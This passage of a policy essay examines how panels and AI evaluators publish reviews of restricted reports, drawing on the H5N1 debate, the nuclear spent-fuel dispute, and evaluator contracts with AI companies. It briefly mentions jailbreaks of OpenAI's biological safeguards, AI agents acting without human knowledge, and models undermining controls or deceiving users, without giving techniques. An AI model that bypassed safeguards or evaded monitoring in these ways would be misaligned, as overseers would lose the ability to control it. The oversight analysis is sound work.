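The board could have made its view much clearer by voting twice on each paper, first as if a secure sharing system existed and then as if it did not. Officials would have learned how much the lack of a system affected the board's recommendations, and readers would have known whether the board had changed its mind about the science.

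### Questions for a panel that advises on release

In November 2012 the board published four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify restricting its release: the research could cause substantial harm to populations of people or animals; the harm could occur soon; countermeasures are missing, weak or in short supply; and misusing the results would take little further information and only expertise and materials that are easy to obtain. A single attribute can be decisive. The board admitted that these assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

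The attributes concern the danger, and the board intended panels to use them with its earlier guidance on benefits. Besides approving or refusing publication, a panel can recommend changing the content, the timing or the audience. To choose among these options, it has to answer four questions, preferably for each sensitive detail rather than for the whole document.

The review should start with who would benefit from the detail and what they would do differently with it. "Public health" is too vague an answer. Inglesby told the senators that surveillance teams analysed very few genetic sequences in real time, and that officials would cull infected flocks whatever mutations they found. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, replied that research often becomes useful only after years of small additions. Both points are sound, but Fauci's would justify publishing almost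 anything, so it can't settle a case where the danger is unusually high.

The panel also needs to know who could cause harm with the detail, deliberately or by accident. Terrorist groups, hostile states and overconfident laboratories differ in skill and equipment, and the detail matters most to those who lack only that piece.

Before deciding that a redaction will protect anything, the panel should ask the researchers for their conference talks and earlier drafts, since the information may already be public. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert who thought the government should never have funded the bird flu studies, still regarded the board's reversal as practical. He said that much of the information was already in the public domain and that the rest would probably leak. But the panel should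 not give up on redaction merely because some related work is public, since the unpublished part may be the hard one.

Finally, the panel has to find out whether controlled sharing is feasible. It requires a lawyer who knows the export rules, a named organisation to run the system, and publishers who will cooperate. After the bird flu affair, *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing such details with those who need to know. If nobody can promise a working system by a particular date, the panel should say what it would recommend without one.

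### Withheld reports on an AI model's biological safeguards

The same questions apply to tests of AI safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI published only a general account of the UK AI Security Institute's reports on ways to bypass OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. A panel advising on how much more to release would face these questions.

Other AI developers would benefit most from the details, because their own safeguards might fail in the same way. Outside researchers could use the details to check whether OpenAI's fixes worked. Most other readers only need to know how many serious weaknesses the institute found and how many remain unfixed. Those numbers would give an attacker little help.

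A person who copies a working attack may need no skill in getting round a model's safeguards, although making a weapon would take much more than an answer from the model. The danger varies between reports, because a simple early attack, if it still worked anywhere, would help a novice more than the sophisticated ones the institute needed by the end.

The panel would have to compare each report with attacks that researchers and hobbyists had already published. If a method is widely known, withholding a report about it mainly prevents people from learning that OpenAI's system was vulnerable.

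This case differs most from bird flu in its countermeasures. A vaccine takes months to make and distribute, but a company can sometimes repair a product it runs on its own computers within days, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Delaying publication is therefore a realistic option, as long as someone sets a date to review the decision. Delay helps less when people have already downloaded a model, because the developer cannot repair their copies.

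Controlled sharing also looks easier than it was in 2012. The readers would be a handful of companies instead of laboratories all over the world, and they already sign confidentiality agreements with testers. But they are competitors, some are in other countries, and a developer may not want its rivals to read a list of its failures. The panel should ask for legal advice on sending the reports abroad before it recommends doing so. Its advice could then be:

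> OpenAI should publish the number of serious weaknesses found and the number still unfixed. Once it has fixed a weakness in its own products, it should send the details to other developers whose models may have the same weakness. If it cannot arrange this within three months, it should tell those developers which type of safeguard failed, without describing the attack. The panel will review the remaining restrictions after a year.

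## Publishing the review and keeping it independent

An advisory body that reviews a restricted report usually has to publish something about it, and what it publishes may reveal secrets its members have read. The sponsor will therefore reasonably want to see the draft first, but a sponsor that can remove a trade secret from a review may also be able to soften a criticism. Readers never see the earlier drafts, so the reviewers have to tell them how much control the sponsor had over the text and how it used that control.

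### What the public version should state

A published review should list what the reviewers read and what they asked for but did not get. It should also describe the authors' redactions to the report under review and any the sponsor later made to the review itself. A panel without full access cannot tell whether the passages the authors removed would have changed its mind, but it can always judge the sponsor's redactions because it wrote the removed text.

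METR reported on both sets in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*. It also tried to mark every opinion that drew on private information, such as its doubts about how similar Opus 4.6 was to its predecessor. Marking each opinion helps readers more than a general statement would, because it shows them which findings they have to take on trust.

If the members disagreed, the public version should give the number on each side and include the minority's reasons in its own words. When those reasons are secret, the panel can still say which finding the members disagreed about. Both sides should approve the final wording. Several members of the American bird flu board said they had no chance to do so.

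Readers also need to know who could change the text, preferably before they reach the findings. METR began its 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests with a note that its nondisclosure agreement required it to send the text to OpenAI for "review and approval". It described Anthropic's veto over the Opus 4.6 review only in an appendix, where fewer people will read it.

Suppose that the panel reviewing the invented hacking report has seven members, none of whom has full access, and that the developer never reveals how the model did on the withheld tasks. The panel's redaction statement could be:

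> None of the seven panel members read the full report. We worked from the redacted version of 3 May and the developer's written answers. The developer refused to disclose how many of the eight withheld tasks the model solved, or to let an independent person check, so we could not rule out that the model reached the 40% threshold. The developer read our draft before publication. It could require us to remove trade secrets and usable methods of attack, but it could not change our conclusions or block publication. It removed one sentence on page 6, about the cost of the test, as a trade secret. That sentence did not affect our conclusions. We also corrected two dates that the developer told us were wrong. Six members found the test adequate for a model working without human help. One member disagreed, and she gives her reasons on page 9.

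Readers learn from the first paragraph that the developer refused to give a number that might have shown the model crossing the threshold. The statement "some information was not available to us" would also have been true, but it would have left out the refusal and why the number mattered. The second paragraph lists the developer's powers as well as the changes it made, because reviewers may write more cautiously for a sponsor that could block them, even if it never does.

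### The National Academies' duty to publish

American law does not let the National Academies keep an entire report secret. According to the General Accounting Office's *Federal Research*, the rule dates from 1997, when the Academies asked Congress for relief from a court decision that had brought their committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. *Public Law 105–153* (1997) exempted the committees from the act's ordinary rules but gave them separate disclosure duties.

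If a final report contains protected material, the Academies must still publish an abbreviated version. The Academies, not the agency that paid for the report, determine whether it contains such material, according to the text in the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. After publication, they must also name the principal outside reviewers (Counsel Stack, *5 U.S.C. § 1014*).

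An agency may not use the Academies' advice unless the Academies have made the required information public. This gives the agency a reason to help with the abbreviated public version only if it wants to use the advice. Congress set no deadline for that version, and the Academies cannot publish facts that the government has classified. Both limits mattered in a dispute over nuclear waste that began in 2004.

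### The dispute over spent nuclear fuel

Nuclear power plants keep used fuel in pools of water because it gives off so much heat when it leaves the reactor. After about five years, the fuel is cool enough to go into dry casks, sealed containers of steel and concrete. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, independent scientists argued that terrorists could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl", as Wald (2005) reported in the New York Times article *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes*.

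Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to commission a classified study from the National Academies on whether spent nuclear fuel was safer in dry casks than in pools. The NRC was therefore paying for a study that might find fault with its own rules.

The dates in the table come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NAS Document* (2004), its report to Congress (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2005) and a letter by its chairman, Diaz (2005).

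| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2004 | The Academies give Congress the classified report |
| 14 September 2004 | The NRC sends the Academies its objections |
| 12 November 2004 | The Academies ask the NRC to review a proposed public version |
| 14 March 2005 | The NRC sends Congress an unclassified criticism of the classified report |
| 29 March 2005 | The NRC gives the Academies the results of a new review of the text |
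| 30 March 2005 | The two staffs reach an agreement |
| 6 April 2005 | The Academies publish the public version |

The NRC's objection was difficult to satisfy. An official told Wald that the problem was "aggregation", meaning that the draft contained no secret facts but readers could combine its facts into something useful to terrorists. An author can delete a secret sentence without help, but fixing an aggregation problem requires knowing which combination of facts is dangerous, and the agency may be the only one able to identify it. A panel that faces this objection should ask the agency, in a classified meeting, for the smallest cut that would solve the problem.

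The two sides also described their contacts differently. The NRC listed a meeting between its commissioners and the committee on 24 January 2005 among its attempts to resolve the issues. The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the public version of the study, describes the meeting as a discussion of what more the commissioners might tell the committee about human factors. The committee worked on the public version at the same two-day gathering, but that was not the purpose of its session with the commissioners.

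In March the Academies took the unusual step of sending members of Congress their own version, which left out the classified facts but still contained other sensitive information. A few days later, the NRC sent lawmakers its criticism, saying that some of the committee's attack scenarios were unreasonable and that some recommendations "lacked a sound technical basis". Its spokesman denied that this was a reply to the Academies, and Congress had asked the NRC to report on what it was doing about the study. But the public could now read the NRC's criticism without being able to read the report.

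E. William Colglazier, the Academies' executive officer, called the NRC's description incomplete and "less than accurate". Two of the study's peer reviewers and one of its authors agreed with him, but they told Wald they could not explain why because the report was still classified.

The public version later supported their complaint on at least one point. In his cover letter to Congress, Diaz had said the Academies found that earlier movement of fuel into dry storage "would be prudent". According to Nuclear Engineering International, the committee wanted the NRC to analyse each plant first, after which the NRC "may conclude" that earlier movement would be prudent at some of them. The committee slightly reworded some findings for publication, but it seems unlikely that the secret wording was stronger on this point, because Wald noticed that Diaz had included the condition himself elsewhere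 in the NRC's criticism.

The agreement came on 30 March, the day the New York Times published Wald's article. Two congressmen had also written to the NRC about the delay. Outside pressure may well have helped, although the NRC had already finished its new review by then.

The public version kept all the findings and recommendations, but the National Research Council said in a "Note to Readers" that it had reworded some of them and removed details that might help terrorists exploit weaknesses. Diaz told Representative Edward Markey in May that the published text had the "vast majority" of the information in the version the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had reviewed. If he meant the November version, the dispute had kept nearly all of the text from the public for almost five months to protect a small part of it. The NRC could answer that the small part was the dangerous one, but outsiders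 cannot check whether that is true.

In a press release, *NRC-NAS Reach Agreement on Spent Fuel Public Report* (2005), Diaz described the difficulty as balancing the public's right to know against the duty to protect information useful to terrorists. The committee accepted that duty too. But the National Research Council recorded that the committee had heard complaints from the public about secrecy, and that NRC staff responded that the public had no "need to know". The committee also warned that security restrictions seemed to be keeping valuable information from the companies that ran the plants, which might have to act on it.

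According to the National Academies' *Information-Gathering Sessions*, the committee had heard unclassified evidence in open sessions and put the papers online. This made publication easier because part of the evidence was public from the start. A panel can go further by drafting the public version alongside the restricted one, and by agreeing with the sponsor on a deadline and an official to settle disputes. The sponsor should also promise not to publish criticism of a restricted report until the public version is out.

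### Publication terms at AI companies

No statute requires anyone to publish a private evaluator's review, so the evaluator's contract determines what readers will learn. Contract terms have changed considerably in a year.

| Review | How the company can keep information private | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, 2026 | Anthropic can redact sensitive information and can veto the whole review | That a review is under way, and whether redactions occurred |
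| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Each company can redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently before it approves any disclosure | METR's conclusions, without company approval, and any redactions it considers highly relevant |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from late 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions and can decline to confirm what employees said | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |
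| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on models used only inside the company stay private | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Anthropic did not use its veto over publication in 2026. The veto was also less dangerous than it sounds, because METR could tell the public throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, and people would have asked what had happened if the review had been blocked. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact information but not block publication.

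The *Frontier Risk Report* gave companies no veto but let them withdraw privately. METR examined how far AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Until a company had approved the disclosure of any non-public information, it could withdraw without METR announcing that it had taken part. A company could therefore apparently read METR's private findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

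METR let companies withdraw from its pilot without being named, so readers cannot know whether any took part besides the four it listed. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. METR could have prevented this by announcing the participants at the start, though some companies might then have refused to join. It offered unnamed withdrawal for a pilot that had no established template, and the option should be easier to drop now that four large companies have completed the pilot.

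Companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Some of the material it removed without a note had supported its main claims. The public therefore saw a weaker case than METR had, even if METR was right that the cuts did not change the conclusions.

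Each company received the public draft a week before publication as a notice, not for approval. METR made small corrections and additions in response. This arrangement is sensible for other reviews because it lets companies point out mistakes without letting them block publication.

### Attestation and internal models

According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing information that an OpenAI employee shares in conversation, unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is correct.

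Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the fact. If it cannot access the records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

There is a good argument for this rule, since an employee may be repeating a rumour, while an attestation puts the company on record and gives it more reason to answer truthfully. However, the company can refuse to confirm a statement that is accurate but embarrassing. Apollo's right to report the refusal helps only if it can be specific. Readers learn very little from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement", but they know what to ask next if Apollo can write "OpenAI declined to confirm whether monitoring ran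 throughout August". Apollo should agree with OpenAI in advance on how much detail it may give.

Apollo plans one report on whether training rewarded models for undermining controls, and another on testing, internal use and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a serious problem without being able to judge whether Apollo was right.

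Transluce has editorial control over its report but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal model may be more capable than any model the public can test. If it deceived its users and the released models did not, the public report could contain only favorable results. To partly compensate, OpenAI has agreed that the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board will receive the full findings. The committee can act on them, but outsiders will have to trust it to do so.

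Transluce can take disputes about redactions to the same committee. The published terms do not specify who makes the final decision if a dispute continues, so a "request" for redaction could in practice be an instruction. Transluce will at least record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its terms easier to compare with those of other evaluators.

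### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

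The companies have real secrets to protect. Both may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, so a leak to a rival could be expensive. No contract could undo the leak. Anthropic says it redacts commercial information only when the public benefit of disclosing it would not justify the harm.

That test is fair in principle, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the training changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were both. A source familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

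Both companies disputed the account of the negotiations in careful terms. Anthropic said the account did not accurately characterise "all" of its discussions, so it may have been accurate about some. Anthropic also said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a relationship.

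This makes some sense, because a new firm may not yet know which details are sensitive. But a firm that has to earn its independence by satisfying the company has a reason to soften its first reports. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, and in October the two had not settled how Faculty would report its findings. A fairer rule would let Anthropic check a new firm's reports more thoroughly for secrets but not let it approve the conclusions.

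OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, though they must agree with OpenAI on what counts as major. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause could work much like a veto if the contract defines confidential information broadly enough.

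In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The evaluators want independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed the same month includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but does not specify how it should work.

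Transluce's agreement shows how far the letter's demands still are from practice. Transluce has editorial control, subject to the redactions and the ban on results about internal models. Its access is narrow, and its published terms do not mention retaliation. Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest demand to write into a contract, because a company that dislikes a report can retaliate quietly by choosing another evaluator next time.

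### How working relationships affect a report

METR has been unusually open about this pressure. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the *Frontier Risk Report* and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety, although a regulator or customer might have found them especially useful.

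METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, as any careful author would. But an evaluator may demand more proof for an unflattering claim than for a flattering one, perhaps without noticing. One safeguard is to list the claims dropped at a late stage and have a colleague who does not deal with the company decide whether each should have stayed.

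The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack raised a similar problem. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they said that when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

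The worry is understandable because a harsh report could lead to fewer inquiries. But an evaluator that softens its reports to keep its access will gradually make that access less valuable. A reader who commented on METR's summary described the imbalance: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

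METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no public evidence that it hid a serious danger. Its openness lets readers take the pressure into account, but they cannot measure its effect because they don't know what METR would have written for a company it never needed to work with again. A company could reduce the pressure by committing to several reviews in advance, so that the evaluator would not lose its next assignment over one critical report.

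### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They were Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry; Mikita Balesni, who had also helped investigate the attack; and Jasmine Wang.

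Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. According to his post, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

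Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denies leaking it and invited OpenAI to write to the three of them directly with any specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter adds that he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

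OpenAI gave a different account. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It did not describe the misconduct publicly.

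Nobody outside the company can settle the matter on this evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since the details could concern private personnel records or the secrets at issue. The researchers have an obvious interest in a version that makes them look principled. But if OpenAI never told Korbak which message broke the rules, he could not answer the charge. thezvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen the investigation either.

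An independent person could review the dismissals much as they would a restricted report. A member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, or a lawyer whom both sides accept, could read the investigation file and question the three people dismissed. The reviewer could then publish whether the three broke a written rule and whether the disclosures fell within their duties, without revealing what they disclosed.

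OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, and remained committed to third-party evaluators. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end that relationship, and it included METR in its embedded assessments in November.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified. Someone who answers an evaluator's questions now has to wonder whether a helpful reply will later count as a leak. The three wrote that their former colleagues were already more afraid to speak. A company that wants a frank review should give its contact a written list of what they may share and name a manager who can quickly approve anything else. Keeping the exchanges in a joint channel, as Anthropic and METR did, would also leave a record in case anyone later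 accused the contact of saying too much.

### Conflicts of interest

Experts in a specialised field have often worked for the organisations they review. The spent fuel committee included Robert Bernero, retired from the NRC, and Frederick Moody, retired from General Electric's nuclear business. One of its peer reviewers, Frank von Hippel, had an interest on the other side because he had co-written the paper that brought the danger to public attention. He thought the study did not go nearly far enough in urging dry storage.

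Excluding all such people would have left the study with less expertise. The Academies published the names and affiliations of the members and reviewers so that readers could look for bias in either direction. Richard Meserve, who had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until 2003, also chaired the Academies' board on radioactive waste. According to the National Research Council, he took no part in overseeing the study but was one of its reviewers. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a reviewer can contribute knowledge without controlling the result.

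An AI company's evaluator may have more at stake than its next contract. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the two companies' interests remain close because Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but readers should not treat its findings as an independent verdict on OpenAI.

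Reviewers who refuse payment, as Transluce has done, remove one conflict of interest but still depend on the company for access. Mother Jones argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine also disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Reviewers should be just as open about payments, free computing, investments and job offers, including any made during the review.

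## Advising on AI evaluations that governments keep secret

A regulator or a court can sometimes make a company hand over a test result. When the government itself holds the result, outsiders depend on Congress, records requests and lawsuits, all of which are slow. An advisory council has the added difficulty that the officials it advises also decide what it may read. In 2026, the United States put much of its testing of AI models under this kind of restriction.

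### The undisclosed US framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security officials build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". If the developer has agreed to take part, the government then asks for up to 30 days of access to the model before its release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

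Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline. Its tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had still decided not to publish it, and that only the companies in the process would get the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies.

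Some of the contents leaked after officials met the companies on 4 August. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models such as gpt-oss, which is a large gap because developers cannot fix the copies people have downloaded.

Governments have good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train on published questions, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. Whether to keep the thresholds secret is harder to judge. A developer that knew the exact limit could tune its model to finish just below it, but if the limit is secret, nobody outside the government can tell how much danger it accepts. These risks don't justify hiding the definitions, the deadlines or the procedure for a company that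 disputes a decision.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the largest companies, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A small developer may therefore have to decide whether to join without having read the rules. The large companies may also have had little time to read them. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said the companies had not seen the details before the August meeting. Both accounts could be true if the draft was vague.

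The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is bad, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. An advisory council could catch the problem, but only if it can read the standard.

### What the records request produced

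On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority, the list of participants and the terms they had accepted. It asked the agencies to hurry because companies were already submitting models for review. It later wrote in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records "is measured in weeks". The National Cyber Director's office replied after ten days that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records, according to a Protect Democracy (2026) court filing.

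Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Two weeks later it had received 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

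A release of 132 blank pages is almost useless. But in a lawsuit of this kind, a judge can order the agency to list each document it withheld and justify withholding it. Such a list works much like a redaction log, and an advisory council could ask for one without going to court.

Protect Democracy overstates part of its case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) when it says that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The administration describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer can in principle decline. But a company that sells to the government may not feel free to decline, and outsiders cannot check the terms to see what happens if it does.

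### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department has a small unit that tests AI models. In 2025, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within a day. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

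The centre used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the decision to officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who wanted to delay publication until the government had implemented the executive order. This explanation would fit the timing, but The Standing is an obscure site, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

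The centre has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official mentioned coordination problems. In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

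People who favour the change argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre could use both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of hiring him, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. More direct contact with the White House could also help when testers find something urgent.

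Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But while the centre publishes nothing, the public cannot compare its reports with officials' public statements, and an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for a change. The centre could protect itself by filing a dated copy of each technical report before it goes to the White House, so that a cleared inspector could later compare the copy with what officials told the public.

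### The report from the President's Council

Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, consists of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of up to 24 scientists, executives and officials. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the council will evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability".

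Some accounts are unclear about the deadline for the council's report. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, which would end on 12 February 2027, and its charter allows an extension, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The council's report presumably must arrive in time for the task force to use it, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, which draws on the White House's account of the meeting, gives no date for the report.

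NDTV's article also does not say whether the council's members will see the classified tests, CAISSI's unpublished reports or only summaries. It does not mention how many members have clearances or whether the public will get the council's report. These are the facts readers would most need to judge the report's value, and the White House could disclose all of them without revealing any test results.

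The council's remit is also broader than the classified framework, which measures hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even if every member read every result, they would learn little about biosecurity or about whether developers can control their models. For those areas the council would need other material, such as CAISSI's reports, companies' risk reports and the records of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

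The council's leaders are close to the work they would judge. TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team* names Kratsios and the investor David Sacks as co-chairs. Kratsios took part in discussions of the framework and helps manage the testing centre. Sacks is an outside participant in the task force that will receive the report. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton said that Sacks would lead a risk study, probably the same one. A month earlier, Sacks had said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

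He may be right, and a person with a public opinion can still weigh evidence fairly. But a sceptical reader will want to know who else examined the evidence, and several members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, have commercial interests in the answer. Both companies are in the framework process, so these two could know the rules while an academic on the same council doesn't.

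A security clearance would not solve this, because a test report on an unreleased model may contain the developer's trade secrets as well as government secrets. Google or OpenAI could reasonably refuse to let the head of Meta read reports on their models. If the council sets up a cleared subgroup, it should leave out executives of AI companies and their suppliers, as well as officials who helped design the tests.

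### Nuclear tests whose results the developer cannot read

Developers may also be unable to see the details of classified tests on their models. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which facts are both secret and useful. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, employs people who know this. Most employees of an AI company are not allowed to read the questions those experts ask or learn why an answer worries them.

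OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 said that using only unclassified information in its testing restricted the company's ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. A model could do badly on every question OpenAI was able to write and still be able to provide dangerous information.

Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) since 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks. Anthropic says in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information, and that the company does not publish the results. Readers of the card therefore learn that the tests took place but not how the model performed. Anthropic also knows much less about these tests than about its own biology tests.

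The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic used the list to develop a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had been right 96% of the time in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

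This works because someone can build a filter without knowing the secret, as long as they can recognise the kind of conversation in which it might come up. If the NNSA reports that a model performed worryingly well, Anthropic can block more conversations or delay the release. Other repairs, such as removing the knowledge from the model, are harder to make from a summary. Anthropic would have to find the relevant documents in its training data, and the agency may be unable to identify them without confirming that they are accurate. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale when a reviewer guesses correctly.

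Anthropic also cannot check the NNSA's work. A tester who understands warheads may not know how to get the best from an AI model, and could report a reassuring score because of poor prompts. The company can reduce this risk by training the testers and supplying a version of the model without safeguards. It should then ask them how many attempts they made at each task and whether the model ever refused. The NNSA could answer both questions without revealing anything about weapons.

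### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in February 2024 that it would publish some of its evaluation results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the tests.

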